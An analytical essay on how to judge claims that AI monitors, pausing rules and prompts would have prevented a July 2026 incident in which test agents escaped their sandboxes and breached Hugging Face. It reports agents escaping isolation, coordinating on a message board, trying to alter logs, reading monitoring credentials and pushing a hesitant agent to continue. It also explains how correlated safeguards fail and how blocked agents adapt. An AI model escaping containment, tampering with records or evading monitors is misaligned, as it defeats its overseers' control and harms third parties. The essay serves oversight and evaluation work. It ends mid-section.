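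Reports from inside OpenAI suggest that there was pressure to keep testing. According to a New York Times summary reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees had emailed executives that new models were not being monitored properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The Times saw the messages, which makes this better evidence than an anonymous complaint. Still, the executives were answering a general worry about monitoring, and they might have treated an actual break-out differently.

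The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who told TIME that models had "broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." This matches what staff did on July 5 and 6. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which OpenAI published later, also fits this account, stating that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. People who see a security flaw will usually fix it, but they may not ask whether the model should still be running.

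A page on July 8 or 9 would more likely than not have led to some kind of pause, but it is much less certain that the pause would have continued after the next repair.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since tried to make the decision to stop easier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eight days before the technical report, describes two time limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If the system has found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

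This would have been fast enough in July if the page had come when OpenAI says it would, "more than a day before" the first theft of data. That means 04:38 on July 10 at the latest. Under the rule, staff would have paused the tests by 05:08, about four and a half hours before an agent shared the exposed Hugging Face credentials. Even at the slower pace of July 19, they would have begun stopping the tests by 10:12, more than 18 hours before any data left Hugging Face's server.

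The rule would have been too slow if it had relied on an alert about the theft itself. An agent began the decisive attempt at 04:35 on July 11 and had confidential data at 04:38. Working credentials were on the message board by 05:04. The rule therefore depends on an early alert, but early alerts are about milder behaviour, which staff can more easily excuse.

Whether the new rule would have required a pause on June 27 therefore depends on what counts as a false alert, which OpenAI doesn't define. That day's alert was accurate, and responders confirmed the activity, explained it and judged it acceptable. If an alert is false only when the activity did not happen, the rule would have required a pause. If staff may also clear an alert because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, the rule would have changed nothing.

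It is also unclear whether the rule covers alerts of that kind. OpenAI describes the rule as part of the system that monitors reasoning, but the alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from a security tool. OpenAI is working on a broader set of triggers that would include security signals. If the same 30-minute window had applied on July 19, staff would have paused the tests by 12:33, about two hours before agents read the stored secrets, according to OpenAI's timeline.

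Nothing yet enforces the rule if people don't respond, because in August OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. The rule also covers only the pause. Staff did halt the tests on July 5, and the problem was the restart two days later. OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can approve a restart but does not say what evidence that person would need. Singh proposes that a safety team with the power to refuse a restart should first review findings from both research and security staff, and that the company should record its reasons.

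The invented example shows roughly how much such a rule could contribute. Suppose 80 percent of relevant pages are severe enough for the rule to apply, staff fail to clear 85 percent of those within the time limit, and they then pause 95 percent of the time. The rule would lead staff to pause on about 65 percent of all relevant pages. On the 20 percent that aren't severe enough, staff would still stop half the time, which adds another 10 percentage points. The chance that staff decide to stop would rise from 50 to about 75 percent, and the chance of prevention from 28 to 41 percent.

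In that example, nearly a third of the monitor's apparent success comes from the rule. A company that copied OpenAI's monitor without the rule would get 28 percent instead of 41. Readers who conclude from OpenAI's paging claim that the breach would not have happened are probably assuming that staff would have followed a rule that did not exist in July.

### When a blocked agent tries something else

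If a safeguard blocks an action but leaves the agent running, the agent can try another way. OpenAI rebuilt its internal service early on July 6. Its timeline lists three failed attempts after that to reach outside addresses through the service, all within 12 hours. An attempt succeeded at 00:06 on July 8, just under two days after the rebuild.

These agents had plenty of time to keep trying. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work on a task, the more likely the model was to probe its isolation and reach the message board. People also adapt, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did by opening a second account.

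The number of agents matters as much as their persistence. If one agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a way around a safeguard, the chance that at least one of 100 agents finds it is 63 percent, and with 700 agents it is over 99.9 percent. These figures assume independent attempts. The real ones would be lower, because most of the agents ran on the same model and probably got stuck in the same places. But once one agent succeeded, all the others could learn how from the message board, so cutting off that communication could have done more to prevent the breach than fixing any single flaw.

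The agents might have found somewhere else to communicate. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a public wiki to share tips on cheating in tests. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July attack used several boards besides the main one, including one they had set up about five hours earlier but used far less.

Adaptation doesn't always succeed. On July 9, agents tried and failed to regain administrator access to the rebuilt service, but they regained it by another method on July 13. A safeguard that only delays agents can still prevent the harm if the test ends before they succeed or someone uses the extra time to step in.

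In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to work on the motive to cheat. Her argument is a reason not to assume that isolation strong enough for the agents of July 2026 would also stop the next model, but it doesn't count against a claim that better isolation would have stopped the July agents.

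### Layers that fail together

Companies often try to block other routes by adding layers of controls. OpenAI recommends several overlapping controls for each security goal and stresses that they should be independent, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. The benefit of a second layer depends heavily on that independence.

Suppose each of two layers fails 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 percent of the time. But if half of each layer's failures come from a single weakness that defeats both, they fail together about 5.3 percent of the time. Adding a third layer with the same weakness only lowers this to 5.0 percent.

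In July, the agents' isolation from one another and from the internet depended on the same internal service, and agents used it to break out of both kinds of isolation. The monitoring was not fully separate from the isolation either. Axios reports that the secrets the agents read on July 19 included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used the credentials to interfere with the tool, but an agent that has broken out of its isolation should not be able to read them. According to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder, models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests.

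One layer, the logging, seems to have worked. Agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, but OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. If that is right, a monitor running in July would have had accurate logs to read.

Safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same people. If a network alert, a reasoning monitor's warning and a colleague's concern all go to staff who believe that hacking tests always look alarming, that belief can lead them to dismiss all three. Paging three teams at once, as OpenAI now does for its most severe alerts, helps only if one of those teams is willing to disagree.

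The agents' own restraint failed in a similar way. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that it should not harm a real system outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. A safeguard that makes each agent more cautious may work well when agents work alone but much less well when they can reassure one another.

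Some measures that look like separate layers are stages of one measure. In OpenAI's new monitor, detectors that read the model's internal activity run all the time and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. This reduces false alarms, but the investigators never check anything the detectors miss. If each of two stages catches 95 percent of the real problems that reach it, the pair catches only about 90 percent.

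### When an early stop would have been enough

Stopping the tests early would have ended the incident only if it had also prevented later agents from continuing the work. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched further groups of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of these joined the board. If OpenAI had stopped the existing runs on July 9 but kept launching new ones, the later agents could still have found the board and taken up the work.

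Later agents can also use what earlier agents leave behind. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the internal service and used it to regain administrator access without having to repeat the original break-in.

There is some evidence that the attack depended on agents still running. Many runs ended early on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and they describe the attack as winding down after that. Agents were still copying Hugging Face's code on July 13, but the drop in activity suggests that ending all the runs two days earlier would have been effective.

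Halting only ExploitGym would have left other work running. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research workload found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials and used them to create content on the site. This shows that agents outside the hacking tests could take some of the same early steps as in the July breach, although OpenAI has no evidence connecting the two incidents.

If staff had stopped every hacking test by early July 10, blocked new launches, cleared the message board and kept the tests off until August, the breach would very probably not have happened in July. The agents did not yet have the Hugging Face credentials, and few other agents seem to have been looking for them. Repeating the July 5 response would have been much less reliable. The first data left Hugging Face about four days after the tests restarted on July 7, so if staff had paused the tests on July 10, repaired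 the service and restarted on July 12, agents working at the same speed could have reached Hugging Face by about July 16.

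## Weighing test results offered as proof

When a company puts a number on any step between detection and prevention, the number usually comes from a test. The company may compare incident rates with and without a safety measure, rerun a monitor on old recordings, or build a new test after the incident and try the measure on it. Incident rates are the best place to start, even though OpenAI has published none of this kind, because we can work out exactly how much they can prove.

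### From an average to one incident

Suppose a company runs many similar agent tests, and the incident rate is 10 percent without a safety measure and 2 percent with it. One test without the measure ended in an incident. How likely is it that the measure would have prevented that incident?

If ten of 100 tests would go wrong without a safety measure and two would go wrong with it, the measure prevents at least 80 percent of the incidents. It prevents eight of the ten if the two remaining failures would also have happened without it. If those two tests would have ended well without it, the measure prevents all ten incidents and causes two new ones. The totals are the same in both cases, and nobody can observe the same test both with and without the measure to find out which is right.

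Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, derived the limits for any pair of rates. Let p0 be the incident rate without the measure and p1 the rate with it, from comparable groups. The chance that the measure would have prevented a given incident is then

- at least max(0, (p0 − p1) / p0), and
- at most min(1, (1 − p1) / p0).

| Rate without (p0) | Rate with (p1) | Lowest chance of prevention | Highest |
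|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 40% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 33% | 44% |

The upper limit matters only when incidents are common. In the last row, just 40 of every 100 tests with the measure end without an incident, so it can't have prevented more than 40 of the 90 incidents that would otherwise occur.

Narrowing these limits requires more data or further assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens them using what is known about how the causes connect. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends them to outcomes with more than two values, which would suit incidents that range from a near miss to a large breach.

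The lower limit is the exact answer if the measure never causes an incident that would not have happened without it. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Even a safety measure can violate it. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when tools or internet access they expected were missing, so tighter isolation could provoke some of the behaviour it is meant to contain. A monitor could also lead staff to relax other checks.

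American courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for responsibility. According to Tian and Pearl, this is a cautious reading of "more probable than not." If p0 is more than twice p1, the chance of prevention must be above 50 percent. But it can also be above 50 percent when the ratio is smaller, for example with rates of 10 and 6 percent.

All of this requires comparable groups, which companies seldom have because they choose where to put their monitors. Suppose a company monitors its 500 less risky tests and leaves 500 riskier ones unmonitored. It finds 10 incidents in the monitored tests and 50 in the others, the same 2 and 10 percent as before. Then it runs an experiment and learns that monitoring all 1,000 would have left 40 incidents. Ten of those are from the less risky tests, so the riskier ones would have had 30 incidents even with a monitor. Monitoring the riskier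 tests would therefore have cut their incidents from 50 to 30, which makes the lower limit 40 percent instead of 80 percent.

### Serious incidents are not average cases

*Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) showed that splitting the tests by features known in advance can narrow the limits. For example, the rates of 10 and 6 percent could be averages over equal numbers of short and long tests. The measure might cut the incident rate from 12 percent to zero on short tests but raise it from 8 to 12 percent on long ones, perhaps because a blocked agent has time to look for a way round the block.

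The split raises the lower limit for all incidents together from 40 to 60 percent. But for an incident on a long test, the limits are 0 and 100 percent, so the data don't narrow the range. Some of the July agents ran for days, so anyone applying an average to them would need to show that it holds for runs of that length.

The same problem affects detection rates. A monitor might catch 95 percent of easy cases, in which an agent states its plan openly, and 40 percent of hard ones, in which the agent reasons in fragments or its misconduct resembles its assigned work. The same monitor would catch 89.5 percent of all test cases if a tenth of them were hard and 51 percent if four fifths were, and a company could honestly publish either number.

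Serious incidents probably include a disproportionate share of hard cases, because existing defences have already stopped many of the easy ones. If 100 of 1,000 cases are hard, this monitor would miss 45 easy cases and 60 hard ones, so 57 percent of the cases it misses would be hard. A second monitor with the same catch rates, and with misses independent of the first's within each group, would also catch 89.5 percent of the original 1,000 cases, but only about 64 percent of the 105 that the first one missed.

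How hard the July incident was to detect depends on the measure. The agents did much of their work through an internal service they were supposed to use, which makes misbehavior hard to spot in network traffic. Detection would have been easier with a monitor that reads reasoning. OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that came across the others' messages and wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." A detection rate from other runs would be weak evidence of whether either tool would have worked in July.

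### What a recording can show

A rerun avoids the problem of averages because it uses the incident itself. If OpenAI feeds the July transcripts to its current monitor and the monitor flags them, that is solid evidence for one step of a prevention claim, detection.

The result of rerunning a monitor on an incident's transcripts is solid evidence only if the monitor gets the information it would have had at the time. A monitor that reads the complete transcript of a three-day run can use the third day to interpret the first. In July, it would have had to judge each stretch of text as it arrived. A live monitor might also have read some activity missing from the transcripts, since the agents' virtual computers sometimes reset and wiped recent records.

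A recording of an incident can't show what would have happened once a safety measure changed the course of events. If a safeguard had blocked an agent's first attempt to get out on July 9, the agent would have tried something else or given up, and the transcript can't show which. A silent monitor is easier to evaluate from a recording, since it changes nothing until somebody reads its alert.

Car makers have gone further, because they can simulate what happens after the brakes come on.

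### Two examples from driving

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's driving system was on. After the crash, Volvo simulated what its braking would have done. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the simulation in its report.

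Volvo took the car's known position and speed and made up 20 versions of the woman's path, varying her walking speed and crossing angle based on video from the car. In each version she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, the sensors worked perfectly and the driver did nothing. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the point of impact. In 17 of the 20 versions, the car slowed enough for her to get past it. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

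This is better evidence than most prevention claims have. The safeguard existed and acted automatically, and the physics of braking is well understood. Varying the path was also sensible, because a single reconstruction might have favored the brakes by chance.

But Volvo ran the simulation itself, and the assumption of perfect sensors matters a lot for a pedestrian in dark clothes at ten at night. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph 1.4 seconds before impact, and the NTSB gives 43 mph as the top speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the system could take at most 28 mph off the car's speed to protect a pedestrian. Even the full reduction would have left the car at about 15 mph, which is hard to reconcile with a simulated impact below 10 mph unless the published limits are conservative.

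The simulation also leaves out the reason Volvo's braking was off. Volvo and Uber both considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably have interfered with each other, and the car had no way to decide between conflicting braking commands. Nobody had built a car that could run both systems together. Building one would have taken engineering work, and it might have performed worse than the simulated car.

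The simulation also didn't measure how often the system would brake unnecessarily. Uber worried enough about this that it made its own system wait one second before any emergency braking, and that wait took up most of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. One unnecessary emergency stop per thousand trips would have meant about 50 stops, and some could have caused crashes, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

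The NTSB testified to a Senate committee that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risk, but it did not say that the woman would otherwise have lived.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, simulated how its software would have driven in real fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) starts from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. It excludes those without adequate records, on roads faster than 45 mph, or with no vehicle that Waymo's could stand in for, which leaves 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed how the vehicles had moved, without knowing what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them. The researchers then replaced each human driver in turn with the software Waymo was using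 in February 2021. They ran every case five times and reported the worst result.

The software took the place of 52 drivers who had started the chain of events, and it avoided all 52 crashes. It also took the place of 39 drivers who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, were unchanged.

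Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the company's public summary, says that the software "completely avoided or mitigated 100% of crashes" apart from those in which another vehicle struck it from behind. That is accurate, but it counts crashes made less severe as well as crashes avoided. In one of the mitigated crashes, the estimated risk of serious injury fell only from 48 to 37 percent. The relevant figure for prevention is 84 out of 91 crashes, or 92 percent.

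Even that figure makes the software look a little better than it should. Many of the 52 drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned across traffic without enough room, and any careful driver would have avoided those crashes too. *Collision avoidance effectiveness* describes how Waymo later ran some of the same crashes with a simulated attentive human at the wheel, which is a fairer comparison than a person who is known to have crashed. OpenAI could similarly compare its monitor with a simple alarm that goes off whenever a test that should have no outside connections makes one. Since agents first reached the internet just after midnight on July 8, such an alarm might have gone off as early as the monitor.

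Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model uncertainty in the reconstructions and that crashes between human drivers may not resemble the ones a driverless fleet would have. Their cases include no uneventful journeys, so the cases can't show whether the software would have caused crashes that humans avoided.

They assumed that the other driver would carry on without reacting. This is cautious for road crashes, because real drivers usually brake or swerve at the last moment, which would help. Replaying an AI agent's recorded actions against a new safeguard similarly assumes that the agent would not adapt. That would favor the safeguard, because an agent trying to get out of its test environment would look for a way around it. To test how the agent would react, OpenAI would have to restart the model, and it has locked away the research model that ran most of the July agents.

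### What OpenAI tested

| Test | Cases | Version | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's braking | 1 crash, 20 variations | the system in the car | avoided in 17, under 10 mph in 3 |
| Waymo's driving software | 72 crashes, 91 simulated drivers | February 2021 | 84 avoided, 4 softened, 3 unchanged |
| OpenAI's reasoning monitor | no figure | "currently deployed" in August 2026 | would have paged staff over a day early |
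| OpenAI's automatic review | "a set of rollouts" | none given | would have flagged "most" dangerous actions in each run |
| OpenAI's system prompt and software | no figure | ChatGPT's or Codex's | tendency under 1 percent of its usual level |

None of these results includes a false alarm rate. This omission matters much more for the monitor than for the cars, because a monitor works by getting someone's attention.

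OpenAI doesn't describe any test behind the claim about its monitor. The company may have rerun the monitor on the July transcripts, or its engineers may have concluded from what the monitor flags that it would have flagged this incident. The precision of "more than a day" suggests a rerun. But OpenAI doesn't say how many transcripts it used, how it chose them, or whether it also tried the monitor on agents that had done nothing wrong.

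The monitor in the claim was probably improved using knowledge of what the July agents did, since OpenAI revised it after the incident. OpenAI also used AI after the incident to search the reasoning in millions of past runs for misconduct. It writes that it improved the recall of these searches, meaning the share of real cases they find, "with the benefit of hindsight." It does not say this about the monitor, which pages staff, but it would be strange if OpenAI had revised the monitor without using what it had learned.

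The claim about July may still be true, but the result is a poor guide to how the monitor would perform in the next incident. For a more informative test, OpenAI could take the monitor it was already using on internal coding work in early July, before anyone knew about the breach, and run it on the July transcripts. Or it could freeze the August version and report how well that version performs on incidents that come to light later.

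Flagging more of everything is also an easy way to raise recall. According to Wijk and colleagues, 53 agents had posted on the main board within three hours of its first message. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in all. Suppose 20,000 were running at that point and the monitor caught 95 percent of the 53, or about 50.

- If it also flagged 1 percent of the others, staff would have had about 200 false flags, and one flag in five would have been real.
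- If it flagged 0.1 percent of the others, there would have been about 20 false flags, and seven in ten would have been real.

An engineer would probably investigate properly in the second case. In the first case, the outcome depends on whether the real flags looked different from the false ones. They may have, since dozens of agents were writing about the same message board. But this was a hacking test, so agents doing exactly what OpenAI had asked would also have written about break-ins and stolen secrets. That makes a false alarm rate of 1 percent or more plausible.

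The number of agents helps the monitor in one way, because it only has to catch one of them. If it had just a one-in-five chance of catching each of the 53 agents, and misses were independent, it would have a more than 99.99 percent chance of catching at least one. OpenAI's claim that the monitor would have caught something early is therefore easy to believe, but OpenAI hasn't said how much else it would have caught.

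Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to search these transcripts for falsified records, and it missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board. The share of agents they found to be interested in such tampering was about 20 percent under a strict definition and about 50 percent under looser ones. A purpose-built monitor could do better, and tampering may be harder to spot than a message board. But a detection rate for these agents means little unless the company also says what it counted as a detection.

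### Automatic review

The evidence for automatic review is a little more concrete, because OpenAI ran the system on some of the transcripts from the incident. OpenAI writes in one passage that the system would have flagged "a multitude" of the agents' dangerous actions, and in another that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it was tested on. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.

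How much protection "most" provides depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose the system flags 80 percent of dangerous actions and an agent attempts ten of them. If the first flag ends the run, the agent has a 20 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous action through. If a flag blocks only that action and the agent carries on, the chance rises to 89 percent. This assumes the flags are independent, but a determined agent would learn from each block and do better. OpenAI's product is closer to the second arrangement.

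It is also unclear which actions the system would have reviewed. In OpenAI's coding product, it reviews only actions that need elevated permissions, and the July agents could post to their message board with the ordinary permissions they had for installing software. A test on every action in the transcripts would have been stricter than the product, while a test limited to the actions the product reviews may have left out much of the early coordination.

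OpenAI also doesn't say how the system treats legitimate work in a hacking test. A reviewer that also flagged attacks on the assigned target would have the same problem as the production classifiers, because it would stop the test along with the breach.

### A hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with its production system prompt and surrounding software, but doesn't make clear whether these were ChatGPT's or Codex's.

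An outsider can't tell how large the tendency was to begin with. A drop from 50 percent to 0.5 percent and one from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent are both hundredfold, but only the first would have changed the July test much. The word "can" may mean that OpenAI tried several arrangements and is reporting the best. The prompt and the software also changed together, so a company that copied only the prompt might not get the same result.

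The number of runs matters especially here because the new rate is so low. Suppose the usual rate is 10 percent and OpenAI saw one violation in 1,000 runs with the production setup. That looks like a hundredfold drop, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.56 percent, so the real improvement could be as small as eighteenfold or as large as several thousandfold.

OpenAI probably didn't run the test on the research model, the one that mattered most. It blocked new ExploitGym runs on July 20 and had stopped running the research model by July 25. Unless it built and ran the new test within those few days, it must have used other models. A prompt may work less well on the research model, because that model was trained to be persistent.

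The July agents already had a written rule, and it failed. It told them to use only one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail the task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. The production prompt may work better because it forbids harm to other systems, whereas the July rule was about how to earn a score. But agents might try to get around this prompt too.

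Even if the drop is real and applies to the July agents, an attack could remain almost certain. Suppose each agent's chance of attacking an outside system falls from 0.1 to 0.001. With 10,000 independent agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 1,000 to 10, but the chance that at least one attacks is still 99.995 percent. To reduce that to 50 percent, each agent's chance would have to fall about 1,400-fold from 0.1. To reduce it to 1 percent, each agent's chance would have to fall about 100,000-fold.

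Tian and Pearl's limits give very different answers here depending on what counts as the incident. If it is an attack by one particular agent, attack rates of 0.1 without the prompt and 0.001 with it mean there is at least a 99 percent chance that the prompt would have stopped that agent. If it is an attack by any agent in the test, the rate is practically 100 percent without the prompt and 99.995 percent with it, so the chance that the prompt would have prevented the incident is less than 0.01 percent. A company could quote the 99 percent figure in good faith, and readers could easily think it applied to the whole test.

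The best reply on OpenAI's behalf is that one willing agent may not be enough. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn things for the rest. A hundredfold drop in all participation would have left about 12 agents using the main board instead of 1,200, and reduced the possible pairs among them from about 720,000 to 66.

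The odds change if an attack needs a minimum number of participants. With an average of ten willing agents among 10,000, an attack that needs at least five has a 97 percent chance of having enough, but one that needs at least 20 has only about a 0.3 percent chance.

Nobody knows what the minimum was in July. The hundreds of agents that joined later made the breach wider, but single agents took some of the decisive steps. One agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and took the first confidential data from the company's server the next day. It probably went looking because others on the board had asked for credentials, so it had some help, though perhaps not from many agents. A hundredfold drop would probably have prevented an attack on the scale of July's, but it is much less certain that it would have kept every agent out of Hugging Face.

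The reply also assumes that the prompt would have worked as well on agents in a group as on agents alone. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it, many after recognising that it was outside their task and wrong. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents in its new test could talk to one another. It could measure the prompt's effect on groups by running many agents with a shared message board on a fully sealed network, with and without the production prompt. If the prompt worked, it would be easy to keep in future tests because, unlike the classifiers, it need not stop agents from attempting their assigned tasks.

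## Giving a verdict and saying how confident it is

Six days after publishing its technical report, OpenAI made a stronger claim than any in it. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about the safeguards for its next model, cites "retrospective testing" for the company's belief that its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident." The August claims were about flagging, paging and a weaker tendency to attack, not prevention. OpenAI published no new results on the July agents with the stronger claim.

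A verdict on a prevention claim has to include both how probable prevention was and how good the evidence for that estimate is. "We believe" leaves both unclear, since it could mean a 60 percent chance or a 99 percent chance, and could rest on a rerun of every July transcript or of a handful. Two reviewers might both say 50 percent, one after watching a thousand simulated runs and the other because they have no idea, and only the second should expect a single new log to change their mind.

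### Words for probability and words for confidence

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have both had to write rules for this. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, is a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the rules for the UN's climate panel. Both assign percentages to words:

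| Term | US intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

A 60 percent chance is "likely" on one scale and "about as likely as not" on another, so a reviewer should give the percentage range next to the term.

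Both systems treat confidence separately from likelihood. ODNI bases confidence on the amount and quality of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the topic. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, "We have low confidence that prevention was very likely" sounds like a probability of about 50 percent, which isn't what it means. ODNI doesn't define the confidence levels.

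Mastrandrea and colleagues define confidence levels more fully. Under their guidance, writers rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. When one finding depends on another, they judge each separately. This is also the right way to treat the three questions about a safety measure: whether it would have alerted someone, whether the AI would then have been stopped, and whether stopping it would have avoided the breach.

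The agreement rating is less useful for the July incident, since most public statements about the safeguards originate with OpenAI. Grading the evidence by who chose the data and who ran the test makes more sense.

### Four grades of evidence

No standard grades exist for prevention claims. These four are a proposal, and the limits in the last column are matters of judgement:

| Grade | What the reviewer has | Strongest verdict it should support |
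|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company statement | Whatever the public facts would support without it |
| 2 | A detailed company report giving the version tested, the sample and the errors | "Likely" |
| 3 | An outside review of data the company selected | "Very likely" that the measure responds to those records, "likely" for anything wider |
| 4 | An outside review of complete data, with independent reruns | "Very likely" for automatic steps, "likely" for steps that depend on staff or on how agents adapt |

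Likelihood terms such as "almost certain" have their US intelligence meanings. Even grade 4 does not reach "almost certain", because no rerun can show what an engineer would have decided or where a blocked agent would have gone next. A measure that removes the activity altogether is an exception. Even without logs, we can be nearly certain that cancelling the test would have prevented the July breach.

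Grades apply to individual claims, not whole documents. OpenAI's 38-page technical report is good grade 2 evidence about what the agents did and when, but it contains only one sentence about what the monitor would have done. OpenAI's summary post adds that its monitors were "very effective" at flagging related activity in "retrospective evaluations," but gives no figure. The paging claim is still grade 1. Wijk and colleagues had nearly complete transcripts of the agents that used the main message board, so their evidence on what those agents wrote is close to grade 4. They had agreed not to assess the safeguards, and offer only a passing guess about them.

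The order of the middle two grades isn't strict. A company's reported count of a monitor's false alarms across every run that week would be better evidence than an outsider's look at 80 transcripts the company had picked.

The limits also apply only to verdicts that a measure would have worked. Showing that a measure would have failed can take much less evidence. If OpenAI published a rerun in which the first page went out on July 12, the paging claim would be false, and nobody would suspect the company of inventing the result.

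OpenAI's September post includes one figure that could help raise a claim's grade. The company built decoy targets into a test based on ExploitGym's hardest tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went after them 56 percent of the time. If the August claim of a hundredfold drop came from the same test, readers would know that the rate fell from 56 percent to about half a percent with the production prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether it was the same test or how many runs there were, and only about 5 percent of the July attackers ran on Sol.

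### The dispute over numbers

Some people think a reviewer should always give a best estimate. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and points out that others can check a clear judgement later. They often do this with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

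Nobody can observe how the July test would have gone with a monitor, so nobody can score "a 30 percent chance that it would have prevented the breach." Reviewers can be scored only on related questions that do get answered. Suppose a reviewer gives a 75 percent chance that an independent rerun would produce a page before 04:38 on July 10. If someone does the rerun, the reviewer's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.06 if the page arrives by then and 0.56 if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent always scores 0.25, so a reviewer whose average is worse than that should stop giving numbers.

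The economist Charles Manski criticizes unwarranted precision, which he calls "incredible certitude." One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 forecast that the health care bills then before Congress would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave a single figure, though nobody could know the effect that precisely. Manski would start with the range the data support under weak assumptions, then show how each stronger assumption narrows it, so that readers who reject an assumption can keep the wider range.

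The climate panel's rules partly support his view. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high. If a process is poorly understood, authors should describe the evidence and the level of agreement without giving a probability.

Some people in intelligence work also object to the numbers. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, argues that no human can forecast behaviour in steps of five percentage points and that analysts should give a general range. ODNI asks for less precision than that, since its band for "likely" is 25 points wide. The same contributor uses "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30 percent, which overlaps both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on ODNI's scale and creates the kind of confusion a fixed scale is meant to prevent.

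Whether a range is enough depends on what the reader has to decide. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, so copying it is expensive. Suppose it would cost another company $2 million a year, and that company expects to lose an average of $10 million a year to breaches without it. Monitoring saves more than it costs if it prevents more than 20 percent of those losses. If the reviewer's range is 30 to 60 percent, the company can go ahead without a best estimate. If monitoring costs $4 million instead, the threshold rises to 40 percent, which is inside the range, so the company needs a best estimate or better evidence.

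A court applying "more likely than not" can also use a range. If the whole range lies on one side of 50 percent, the question is settled. If it crosses 50 percent, whoever has the burden of proof may well lose. For the general public, a range is usually safer than a best estimate, because newspapers will quote the estimate and leave out the range around it. But a range alone lets the company quote the top and its critics quote the bottom. If the range would run from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent, the reviewer should decline to give one and say what information is missing.

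### A verdict on the paging claim

Here is how a reviewer might judge the rewritten claim, in which the August monitor covers every ExploitGym run from July 7 and everything else stays as it was:

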